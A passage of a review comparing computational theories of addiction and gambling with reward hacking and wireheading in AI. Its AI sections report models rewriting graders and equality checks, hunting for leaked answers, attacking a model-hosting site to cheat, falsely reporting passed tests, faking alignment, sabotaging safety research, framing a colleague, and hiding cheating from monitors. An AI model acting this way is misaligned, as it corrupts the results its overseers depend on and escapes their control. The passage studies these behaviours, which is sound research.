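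The support for Redish comes from the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. The share of their presses made on the cue's lever fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, but this drop was not statistically significant. In the eight comparable food rats, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. In a group of seven, a real drop of 17 points could easily fail to reach significance. Jaffe and colleagues also noted that the nicotine rats might have needed more training with the second cue.

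They suggested that cocaine and nicotine might differ because the drugs affect dopamine neurons differently. Nicotine makes these neurons fire in bursts, much as an unexpected reward does. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine and reduces the neurons' firing. If the brain learns from the bursts, Redish's theory fits nicotine better than cocaine, the drug he based it on.

Redish takes the nicotine result as confirmation. Only a minority of people who use drugs become addicted, and a similar minority of rats continue to work very hard for them, so he argues that the model may describe this minority while the rest keep the drug at a comfortable level. This is reasonable, but it protects the theory from most negative results unless researchers identify the vulnerable animals in advance. Researchers could select the rats that choose cocaine even when saccharin is available, which are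 also the rats that will cross an electrified floor to get it. When Redish wrote in 2021, nobody knew whether these rats also failed to show blocking.

### Recording the response to drug cues

The central prediction is that dopamine neurons should come to respond more to drug cues than to any other cues. In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) recorded the same neurons' responses to opioid and sucrose cues. They trained rats with three tones. One came before sucrose, another accompanied an infusion of the short-acting opioid remifentanil, and the third had no consequence. A comparison group never received the opioid.

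In the rats given the opioid, 21 neurons that were probably dopaminergic responded no more strongly to the opioid tone than to the sucrose tone. The rats could tell the tones apart, and in a later test they worked harder for the opioid than for sucrose. The drug had still changed the neurons, which responded more strongly than those of rats that had never had it to the sucrose tone, the sucrose itself and even the neutral tone. A second experiment compared water with the same water plus remifentanil and also found no difference in the neurons' responses to the cues.

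Repeated opioid use seems to have strengthened responses to cues in general, whereas Redish's model predicts stronger responses only to drug cues. This is a serious problem for the model's account of opioids, but less decisive for cocaine and nicotine, which act on dopamine in other ways. Remifentanil also affected firing slowly, over tens of seconds, so its effect may not match the brief, well-timed surge assumed in the equation.

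Studies of ordinary rewards suggest that long-term cocaine use damages the error signal itself, whereas Redish's equation adds something to an otherwise healthy signal. *Expectancy-Related Changes in Dopaminergic Error Signals Are Impaired by Cocaine Self-Administration* found that in rats with a history of cocaine use, dopamine neurons responded weakly and at imprecise times to unexpected rewards, and failed to reduce their firing when an expected reward did not come. In people with chronic cocaine addiction, brain imaging shows smaller prediction errors in the ventral striatum, as Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System* reports. These findings don't show how large the error is when the reward is the drug.

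### Rational addiction

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had proposed in 1988 that an addict may be making no error at all. In their theory, a person chooses how much of a drug, c, to take in each period so as to maximise total discounted utility:

u(c₀, h₀) + γu(c₁, h₁) + γ²u(c₂, h₂) + …

Here u is the satisfaction the person gets in one period, and h is a stock of past use that grows with each dose and fades with time. The theory's main assumption is that a larger stock increases the value of the next dose. Someone with a large stock may foresee all the harm and still keep using, because the misery of quitting comes first and γ discounts the benefits that follow.

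Redish's agent, by contrast, errs by its own standard, since it ends up rejecting larger rewards for smaller ones. Redish also replaced Becker and Murphy's constant rate of discounting with a hyperbolic one, which falls steeply at first and more slowly later, but he did not make this the cause of addiction. In 2004 he argued that the response to price could distinguish the theories, because rational addiction predicted normal elasticity for drugs. By 2021, he was describing growing inelasticity as a prediction of both theories. If so, the response to price can't distinguish them. Evidence that users overestimate what the drug will give them would count against rational addiction.

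### Set points

Other models treat drug-taking as regulation, like eating to relieve hunger. Tsibulsky and Norman proposed in 1999 that a rat with free access to cocaine presses the lever whenever the drug in its body falls to a threshold level L. A dose of size q raises the level to L + q, and the body then clears the drug at a rate k. The time until the next press is therefore

T = (1/k) × ln(1 + q/L)

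A dose equal to the threshold gives a wait of one half-life of the drug, and a dose three times as large gives a wait of two. Rats do wait longer after larger doses. Manu (2025) points out in *Rethinking computational models of addiction* that simple reinforcement learning suggests the opposite, since a larger reward should make an animal respond faster.

Keramati and colleagues combined this idea with learning. In their approach, the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it brings the body closer to a set point h*:

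r = |h* − h before| − |h* − h after|

If the set point is 5, a dose of 2 is worth +2 to an animal at level 3 and −2 to one already at level 5. A learning agent can use this reward in the ordinary equations. If long-term use slowly raises the set point, the agent will need more of the drug to reach it, so its intake will escalate. The fault is then in the task, because the agent is accurately pursuing a target that has moved.

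In 2009, Dezfouli and colleagues added a changing baseline to Redish's equation. In simplified form, they subtract from the error a quantity b that grows with long exposure to the drug. Once b equals D, the error on a drug step can fall as low as D − b = 0, so the drug's value stops growing. The learned value of an ordinary reward R now settles at R − b, so everything else in the person's life loses value. The model keeps Redish's surge but removes the unlimited growth that he doubted.

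Set-point models are hard to reconcile with drug seeking during abstinence. In later work, Tsibulsky and Norman found that rats seek cocaine only when its level in the body is between a lower threshold that primes them and an upper one that satisfies them. Yet Grimm and colleagues reported in 2001 that rats' cocaine seeking increased over a period of abstinence, when their bodies contained none, an effect known as the incubation of craving. Manu argues that this effect is evidence for memory and expectation as causes. A displaced set point could explain why craving persists for weeks, but it does not easily explain the increase.

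### Wanting and liking

In all of these models, an addict can still enjoy the drug, but many addicts say they no longer do. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explained this by separating two processes that everyday speech combines. "Liking" is the pleasure felt when an outcome comes. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a cue or reward exerts on attention and action. The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary conscious desire, since a person can feel this pull without expecting any pleasure.

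The evidence began with the recognisable expressions rats make when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Drugs that changed dopamine signalling altered how hard the rats worked for a reward but not these expressions, while drugs that acted on opioid signalling did alter them. Dopamine therefore seemed to affect "wanting" and not "liking". There were already hints of this division in early experiments with electrical stimulation of the human brain, where the stimulation that patients repeated most was not always the most pleasant.

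Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, expressed "wanting" as a learned value that the body's current state rescales. In the version they recommend for most situations,

"wanting" = κ × V

where V is the learned value of a cue and κ depends on hunger, intoxication or lasting changes in the dopamine system. When κ = 1, the model is ordinary temporal-difference learning. Repeated drug use raises κ, so a cue can trigger intense "wanting" while the person's memory of the drug, and their prediction of how much they will enjoy it, stay accurate.

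In another version, "wanting" is V + log κ, so an unpleasant thing can become attractive. With V = −1.3 and κ = 10, for example, "wanting" is about 1.0. Rats normally avoid a cue that predicts an intensely salty taste. When researchers made rats salt-deficient for the first time, the cue became attractive at once, before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

Redish treated "wanting" as roughly the same thing as learned value, so in his model a cue's pull grows only as further doses update V. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, it can change immediately, with no new dose and no prediction error. The salt experiments found such immediate changes, which Redish's equation cannot produce, but they do not show that addiction works this way.

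The recordings of opioid cues don't fully support incentive salience either. A higher κ could explain why neurons in drug-exposed rats responded more strongly to the sucrose tone. But it can't explain why their response to the neutral tone also rose, because that tone has a learned value of zero, and multiplying zero by κ gives zero.

### Drug users' choices and recent criticism

The value people place on a drug relative to other rewards best tracks the severity of their addiction. Hogarth and Field (2020), in *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, reviewed 27 studies in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward, such as food. In all 27, more dependent users chose the drug more often. In seven of the studies, researchers also showed participants drug-related pictures, which made them choose the drug more, but the size of this effect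 was unrelated to how dependent they were.

This is hard to reconcile with incentive salience, or any other theory in which an unusually strong response to cues makes someone addicted. It fits Redish's claim that addicts overvalue the drug, but it fits rational addiction equally well, and it can't show whether the drug's value is too high or the value of everything else is too low. Many participants were student smokers and drinkers, and most of the studies measured dependence and choice at the same time, so they cannot establish which came first. Redish's equation also has no term for mood, although Hogarth and Field found that low mood increased drug choice most reliably in people who said they used drugs to cope with bad feelings.

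Manu argues more broadly against prediction-error models. Mice that cannot make dopamine still come to prefer cocaine, so dopamine can't be the only route to drug reward. The models don't explain why people start using drugs, and they represent craving as a single number. Manu also argues that they don't account for relearning, and so can't explain why many people recover without treatment.

The last objection is only partly right, because Redish's floor applies only when the drug arrives. If the agent in the worked example has had 1,000 doses and then finds no drug where it expected one, the error is −3.41 and V falls by 0.34, as much as the previous 136 doses had added. This makes recovery too easy. Animals that have stopped responding often start again, and Redish conceded that his equation describes this badly. If a person instead stays away from the situations where they expect the drug,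 no errors occur, so V remains at 3.41 and they are as vulnerable to relapse after a year as after a day. This is consistent with the lasting risk of relapse, but it doesn't explain why craving grows during abstinence.

Dopamine may not carry the error that these models need. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) concluded that brief dopamine signals help animals learn which events go together, without directly giving those events value. The study suggested that drugs may be an exception, because they release dopamine for much longer and with little relation to outside events, which could give excessive value to whatever cues are present. Part of Redish's theory might therefore be right even if its account of normal learning is wrong.

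A single mechanism is unlikely to cover every drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence that, in people and rats, surroundings affect the appeal of heroin and cocaine in opposite ways. This would be hard to explain if both drugs were rewarding only because they raised dopamine. More recent accounts tend to combine mechanisms. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, attribute addiction to a combination of cue-triggered "wanting", habit and the relief of unpleasant states. Redish had moved the same way by 2008, when he included the mechanism from his prediction-error model as one of ten vulnerabilities to addiction.

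Gambling involves no chemical that could supply the term D, so it needs a different explanation. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) describes a simulated agent whose error stays positive without any drug effect. The agent represents each situation only by how it leads to the goal, and it formed this representation while following a policy of never resisting temptation. It can adjust how much the goal is worth but can't revise the representation, so its estimates never match the true values. After a few episodes, the error at the goal stops shrinking and stays large.

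## Reward hacking and wireheading compared with addiction

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Wireheading is the special case in which an agent manipulates the reward signal or its source instead of doing the task. Both resemble addiction in behavior, because the agent repeats something useless and neglects its task. In Redish's theory, though, addiction arises because the drug produces a positive prediction error that learning cannot remove. By that standard, an agent that hacks its reward has the same disorder only if its prediction error also stays above zero.

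### A flawed reward, correctly maximised

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a program that played a boat-racing game and sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Suppose that circling earns a bonus of 0.1 on every step and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. Circling always leads back to the same state, so the prediction error is

δ = 0.1 + 0.99V − V = 0.1 − 0.01V

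The error δ shrinks as V rises and reaches zero when V is 10, so learning can compensate for the bonus. If δ had a floor of 0.1, as in Redish's model of a drug, V would rise forever. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two cases compare as follows.

| Steps spent circling | Value with a bonus of 0.1 | Value if the error can't fall below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 9.93 | 50 |
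| 10,000 | 10.00 | 100 |

The boat's value of 10 for circling is also correct, since a bonus of 0.1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, adds up to 10. The boat keeps circling even after it has nothing left to learn. The fault is in the task, as it was for the cleaning robot that tipped out its dust.

Giving future rewards more weight makes this fault worse. Suppose finishing the race gives a reward of 5 and ends the game. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling is worth 10, so a boat at the finishing line turns back. With γ at 0.95, circling is worth only 2, so the boat finishes. Theories of addiction usually attribute addiction to the opposite tendency, giving the future too little weight.

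The error also disappears when a language model learns to hack. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking almost every time by the end of training. They used group relative policy optimization, so the weights nearly stopped changing once every answer in a group earned the same score. The model kept hacking even though hacking no longer produced an error to learn from.

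### Tampering with the reward

Suppose an agent normally gets a reward of 1 per step and discovers that it can overwrite that number with 100. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the learned value of doing so rises to 10,000. At that point the prediction error is 100 + 9,900 − 10,000 = 0. The reward is a hundred times larger, but learning still removes the prediction error, as it did for the boat's bonus.

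The agent could put this off by raising the number by 1 on every step. If it stores a single value for the whole activity and learns at a rate of 0.1, its expectation lags behind and the error rises until it levels off near 1,000. This can last only until the number reaches the largest the computer can store. An agent that could read the current number might learn to expect the next increase, which would remove the error sooner.

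An agent would have to tamper with its prediction error, δ, to reproduce Redish's floor on δ. If an action forced δ to be at least 0.1, then with a learning rate of 0.1 the action's value would rise by at least 0.01 each time, however high it already was. In Redish's theory, cocaine acts on the prediction error in this way. Ordinary wireheading changes the reward instead, and the agent still subtracts what it expected from that reward.

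METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model tampered with its tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had given it programming tasks. In one run, o3 replaced the grading program with one that always reported a perfect score. In another, it changed the equality check so that any answer would match the correct one. METR was testing the model, not training it, so no reward depended on these scores and the tampering was not wireheading in the strict sense. According to METR, o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks.

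### The unpredictable screen

Designers sometimes give an agent a curiosity bonus to encourage it to explore. The agent predicts what it will see next, and the bonus is the square of its prediction error. In a maze, a new corridor yields a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks as the agent learns what is in the corridor.

Now suppose that one wall of the maze has a screen that shows a 0 or a 1 at random on every step. The best possible forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The agent can't improve on this forecast however long it watches, so the bonus never fades. The bonus for exploring each corridor eventually falls below the bonus for watching the screen, so the agent stops in front of the screen.

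The forecasting error lasts forever, but it is a compensable signal because the agent receives it as reward and can learn to expect that reward. With γ at 0.99, the value of watching settles at 25, where the reward prediction error is 0.25 + 24.75 − 25 = 0.

The screen still resembles a drug in one way. Novelty normally loses its appeal as an animal or program gets used to it, but the screen's novelty doesn't wear off. The fault is in the task, because the bonus rewards surprise when the designers wanted learning. They could instead reward the reduction in forecasting error from one visit to the next. The bonus would then be 0.5 for a corridor where the squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, and zero for the screen.

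### Values inflated by noise

Q-learning applies temporal-difference learning to actions. It values the next state s′ by the best action available there:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

But the agent has only estimates of these values, and the largest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose a state offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate is then about 1.54 on average, so the agent expects 1.54 from a state that is worth nothing. This average is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

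The mistake can then compound, because the agent uses the inflated value of one state to estimate the value of the state before it, a process called bootstrapping. If every state has the same noise and the noise never averages out, the bias b in each action's value must satisfy

b = γ(b + 1.54)

This gives a bias of about 14 when γ is 0.9 and about 152 when γ is 0.99. These are worst cases, since the noise normally shrinks as the agent gains experience.

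Once the bias has settled, the prediction error averages zero even though the values are still wrong, because the agent is comparing one inflated estimate with another that matches it. Further experience usually corrects the values if the agent tries each action many times with a gradually falling learning rate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings may never try the action it overvalues, so the overestimate can persist.

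The Q-learner overestimates the reward it will get, like the addict in Redish's model but unlike the boat. The learning method causes the error in both the Q-learner and the addict. But trying an overvalued action normally lowers the Q-learner's estimate, whereas each dose raises the drug's learned value in Redish's model. Double Q-learning corrects the Q-learner's error by changing only the arithmetic. It keeps two sets of estimates, chooses the best action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. If the noise in the two sets is independent, the chosen action's estimated value in the example averages 0, which is the correct value.

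### How often language models hack

In METR's tests, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 hacked in every run of one of them. METR suggests that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder. These tasks also let the model see the whole scoring function, which makes cheating easier and may give the model the idea of cheating.

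Newer models have also cheated often on hard tasks. Rogero cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at one set of programming tasks. The coding company Cursor used an AI judge to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another set and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. The studies that Rogero compares disagree on whether hacking increases with ability.

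Reinforcement learning probably contributes to reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling model with more reinforcement learning, in 13.9%, though this compares only one pair of models. Models can also exploit a task without practising on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple grid-based games without training them on the games. The models earned high visible reward but did badly on hidden safety objectives.

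The behaviour can also continue when there is nothing to gain. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the project's history and then in less obvious places. Gui attributes this to a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where answers did leak. METR had noticed something similar when o3 tried to read programming contest answers that nobody had supplied.

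This resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the experimenter has disconnected the drug. But the rat learns from each unrewarded press, whereas a deployed model does not learn from a failed search and can repeat it in the next conversation. The fault Gui describes comes from experience, because the shortcut worked in training but fails in the new environment.

The models' increasingly elaborate searches occurred mostly on the hardest problems, where an honest attempt was least likely to succeed. A model may search harder because its alternative is poor, so the searches alone don't show that it resembles an addict who will do anything to get a drug. To show the overvaluation that Redish describes, researchers would have to find models that prefer a difficult hack to an honest solution they could easily produce.

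### Hacking against the user's wishes

METR showed o3 one of the model's own plans to cheat and asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time. Telling o3 in advance not to cheat made little difference. METR tested this by adding various instructions to one task, running o3 20 times with each, and counting how often its first response included a plan to hack.

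| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a difference of 10 percentage points is two runs, so these figures don't show that any of the instructions helped or hurt. Instructions have had more effect on some later models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that an instruction against hacking reduced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

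METR asked o3 what the user wanted, and o3 did not express any wish of its own to stop. Its answers therefore do not show the conflict of a smoker who lights a cigarette while sincerely wanting to quit. An employee who pads an expense claim can acknowledge, without inner conflict, that the company would object. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its hack was what the user intended, which looks more like a mistake about the instructions.

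The way developers train models could produce the same gap between words and actions. METR points out that its tests are probably more like the settings where reinforcement learning rewards high scores than those where developers train models to follow instructions. A model could learn to cheat in one kind of setting and to condemn cheating in the other. Accounts of addiction based on competing systems, by contrast, describe a conflict between habit and planning over the same choice at the same moment. A model would resemble a person with an addiction more closely if it took steps to prevent its own future hacking, as a smoker might throw away a packet of cigarettes. METR's questions did not test for this, and whether models pursue reward at all is a separate dispute.

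Ordinary temptation can't explain the frequency of the behaviour either. METR's human participants attempted the same tasks with money at stake, so they had a reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had hacked as the models did. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### When a task is going badly

People often cheat when an honest attempt is failing, and some experiments suggest that a related internal state affects language models. In 2026, Anthropic reported finding 171 representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) explains that these representations are patterns of network activity that track states such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, and that they influence what the model writes. The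 paper accepts part of the evidence but argues that the patterns lack much of what defines emotion in animals, such as the way fear reorganises attention and speeds up decisions.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Bad* that Anthropic found that the representation of desperation causes more reward hacking, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text. They then looked for a more specific cause. They had three models write short stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, with no cheating and no emotional words. They averaged a model's internal activity for each kind of story and took the difference, which gave a direction in the model's activity that they called "task badness". When they told a model that its program had failed a test for the Nth time, task badness rose with N until about the tenth failure. Changing another number in the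 same sentence had no comparable effect.

They next gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before it cheated, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the activity in that layer. In runs without cheating, task badness rose by only 0.2 percentage points. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

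To test for a causal effect, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added task badness to the model's activity or subtracted it while the model worked, a technique called steering. On one task, Qwen cheated 97% of the time without steering. Subtracting increasing amounts of task badness reduced this to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. On a second task, adding a moderate amount raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%. Subtracting desperation also reduced cheating, but by less.

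The fall to 39% is more encouraging than the fall to zero. At the moderate setting, Qwen still identified the tests as contradictory but submitted honest attempts for longer. At the strongest setting, it stopped cheating because it no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even just after receiving a message that they had failed.

After Qwen cheated, task badness dropped from 6.5% to 0.8%, while it stayed at 5.6% in the runs without cheating. Task badness is measured along a direction that tracks whether a task is going badly, so it should drop once the tests pass, however the model made them pass. This explanation is simpler than withdrawal relief, the first of Redish's ten vulnerabilities, which the drop also resembles. Relief explains addiction only if it reinforces drug-taking, and Qwen's weights did not change during these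 runs.

The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before hacks on the impossible coding tasks but not on a set of business tasks. Task badness may therefore be a warning sign of hacking in only some models.

### From hacking to other misconduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that the models could cheat on. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in other situations. Some sabotaged safety research or only pretended to accept the aims of their training. Earlier that year, *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues, found that training models on examples of harmless cheating could lead to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated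 harmful behaviour.

The effect varies widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models. Most learned to hack, but their overall rates of misconduct were only about 2% to 15%. Much of this misconduct came from a single test in which a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In the worst run, the model did so 71% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the four, behaved better overall after one version of the training than before it. In other training runs, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack a wide range of coding tasks with almost no change in their behaviour elsewhere.

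Jose and Stastny did reproduce the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct, and their experiment comes closest to explaining it. They trained some copies of Llama with a prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. These copies also learned to hack, but on tests of other misconduct they scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The hack still earned the same reward, but the permission changed what the model learned about itself or its situation.

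That is strong evidence that the error signal does not cause the spread. If a large or lasting error caused it, a sentence giving permission should not prevent it, because permission changes neither the reward nor the calculation of the advantage. Redish's equation also has no term for whether the user thinks taking the drug is wrong. Addiction can lead to lying and theft too, but often because the person needs money for the drug or wants to hide its use, whereas the model that framed a colleague did not do so to get another chance to hack.

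A second experiment supports an explanation based on associations. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their consequences. When the model later learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking produced the change alone. A model that learns to hack may therefore acquire other traits, including bad ones, that its earlier training associated with hackers.

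### Remedies and what they change

The most direct remedy for reward hacking is to repair the task. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their coding environment, the model did not learn to hack and showed no comparable rise in misconduct. Repairs help in practice too, but Rogero warns that capable models often find another way to cheat. Doctors have no equivalent option for cocaine because they can't simply remove its effect on dopamine.

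Developers can also use a second model to detect hacking and subtract reward when it finds any. METR cautions that this rewards any hack the monitor misses, so the model may learn to hide its cheating. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. Forbidding hacks in the prompt is also weak protection. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised the hacking.

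Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the hacking from spreading, not to stop it. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that common interventions can leave misconduct in place but hidden, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests might still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

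The permission also seems to matter most while the model is learning to hack. Jose and Stastny tried to give it in advance by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then reflected this view, even when challenged, but this did not reliably reduce misconduct after it learned to hack. Its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents.

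OpenAI reports a large improvement on a different measure. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test of how often models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that rate as 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

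## Impulsive choice, gambling and uneven learning from wins and losses

Gambling involves no drug that distorts the prediction error, so researchers look for a fault in the ordinary parts of reward learning, such as how steeply a person discounts delayed outcomes or how much more a win changes their expectations than a loss does.

### Discounting and reversals of preference

With a discount factor γ, a reward r that comes after d days is worth V = rγᵈ. This is exponential discounting, and it removes the same fraction of value with each day of delay. The choices of people and other animals usually fit a hyperbolic formula better:

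V = r/(1 + kd)

The parameter k sets how steeply a reward's value falls with delay. At k = 0.25, the first day of delay removes 20% of the reward's value, while the eleventh removes about 7% of the value left after ten days.

Suppose someone can choose between £60 on a certain day and £100 four days later. The table gives the present values of the £60 and the £100 as the first day approaches.

| Days until the £60 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Exponential, γ = 0.9 |
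|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 against 22.2 | 6.4 against 4.4 | 20.9 against 22.9 |
| 2 | 40.0 against 40.0 | 38.4 against 26.2 | 48.6 against 53.1 |
| 0 | 60.0 against 50.0 | 60.0 against 41.0 | 60.0 against 65.6 |

Ten days before the £60 is available, the hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the £100. Two days before, they value the options equally, and on the day they take the £60. Similarly, a gambler may resolve on Monday to stay away from the casino on Friday and then go anyway. A gambler who expects this change of mind might give someone else their bank card.

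Preference doesn't reverse in either exponential column. If the £60 is t days away and the £100 comes four days later, the ratio of their values is 60γᵗ/100γᵗ⁺⁴, which simplifies to 0.6/γ⁴ and doesn't depend on t. So an AI agent with one fixed discount factor can't switch preference just because both rewards have come closer. With γ at 0.8, it takes the £60 at every delay, so it has no reason to restrict its own later choices.

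An agent with a short horizon instead consistently neglects the distant future. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 now and a loss of 10 after 20 steps. At γ = 0.9, the loss counts as 1.2, so the agent declines. At γ = 0.8, it counts as 0.12, so the agent accepts every time.

A program can reverse its preference if it discounts in another way, such as by averaging the values from two daily discount factors, 0.9 and 0.5. It then chooses £60 now over £100 in four days (60 against 35.9), but £100 in 14 days over £60 in ten (11.4 against 10.5). A language model's answer to the same question depends on what it has learned about such choices, so the discount factor in its training algorithm doesn't determine whether its preference will reverse.

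People with gambling problems tend to discount delayed rewards steeply. *Disordered gambling* cites a comparison in which they discounted more steeply than people dependent on cocaine, which suggests that drug damage is not the only cause. They also chose smaller, sooner rewards more often when the options appeared over pictures of gambling that made them crave it.

It is less clear that steep discounting leads to addiction. In *Risk, reward and loss in addictive behavior*, Kräplin, Joshanloo and colleagues (2025) followed 338 young adults in Dresden for six years and estimated k at three points. A rise in a person's k did not predict heavier use or more symptoms three years later. Most participants were well educated, their addictive problems were mainly mild to moderate, and none had a gambling addiction, so the result may not hold for severe cases. Discounting also can't explain why a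 gambler expects to come out ahead, because a slot machine takes the stake and pays the prize within seconds.

### Learning more from wins than from losses

An agent can develop that expectation if it has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. It adds α₊δ to the stored value when the prediction error δ is positive and α₋δ when it is negative. Suppose a reward of 1 comes with probability p, and otherwise nothing. A win raises the value by α₊(1 − V) and a miss lowers it by α₋V. The value stops drifting when the two balance on average, α₊p(1 − V) = α₋(1 − p)V, which gives

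V = α₊p/(α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

With equal rates, V settles around p, the correct value. With p = 0.5, α₊ = 0.2 and α₋ = 0.1, it settles around 0.67. The agent then expects a third more than it gets on average, and further experience doesn't correct this. For a given p, the bias depends only on the ratio of the rates. If both are halved, as in the slow learning that some models of depression propose, V takes longer to settle around the same value.

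The prediction errors don't average to zero. At a value of 0.67, half the trials produce an error of 0.33 and half produce −0.67, for an average of −0.17. The agent still overvalues the outcome because it discards part of each negative error, whereas in Redish's model of cocaine, the drug causes overvaluation by keeping the error positive.

A small imbalance between learning from wins and learning from losses can make a losing slot machine seem worth playing. If a machine pays three times the stake with a probability of 0.3, it returns 90p per pound on average. An agent that learns twice as fast from wins as from losses settles on a winning probability of 0.46 and so expects £1.38 back. The machine seems worth playing once the learning rate for wins (α₊) is more than about 17% higher than the rate for losses (α₋).

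### What the patient studies found

Two brain-imaging studies from 2023 estimated these learning rates in people with gambling problems and got different results. Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, tested 17 people with problem gambling, 29 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 34 healthy volunteers. On reward trials, participants chose between two images that each gave them some chance of winning a point. On avoidance trials, each image carried some chance of losing a point.

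On the reward trials, the gamblers had a higher α₊ and a lower α₋ than the volunteers, a combination that makes a bad bet seem better than it is. The people with obsessive-compulsive disorder differed from the volunteers only in having a lower α₋. Brain activity differed in a similar way. The gamblers' anterior insula responded more strongly to positive errors, while in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, parts of the prefrontal cortex and striatum responded more weakly to negative errors.

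Learning rates did not clearly differ between the groups on the avoidance trials. A negative error on a reward trial means only that the participant did not win a point, so the gamblers under-learned from missed wins. The study gives no evidence that they under-learned from losing points they already had. The groups also did not differ reliably in how often they chose the better image, or in simpler statistical analyses of how past outcomes affected their choices, so the finding depends on the learning model being right.

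Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023), in *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, reanalysed data from 18 people with gambling disorder, 20 with cocaine use disorder and a comparison group of 18. Participants chose between two coloured shapes, one of which was correct on 85% of trials, and the shapes swapped roles after 10 to 15 correct responses. Neither patient group differed from the comparison group in learning rate for reward or punishment.

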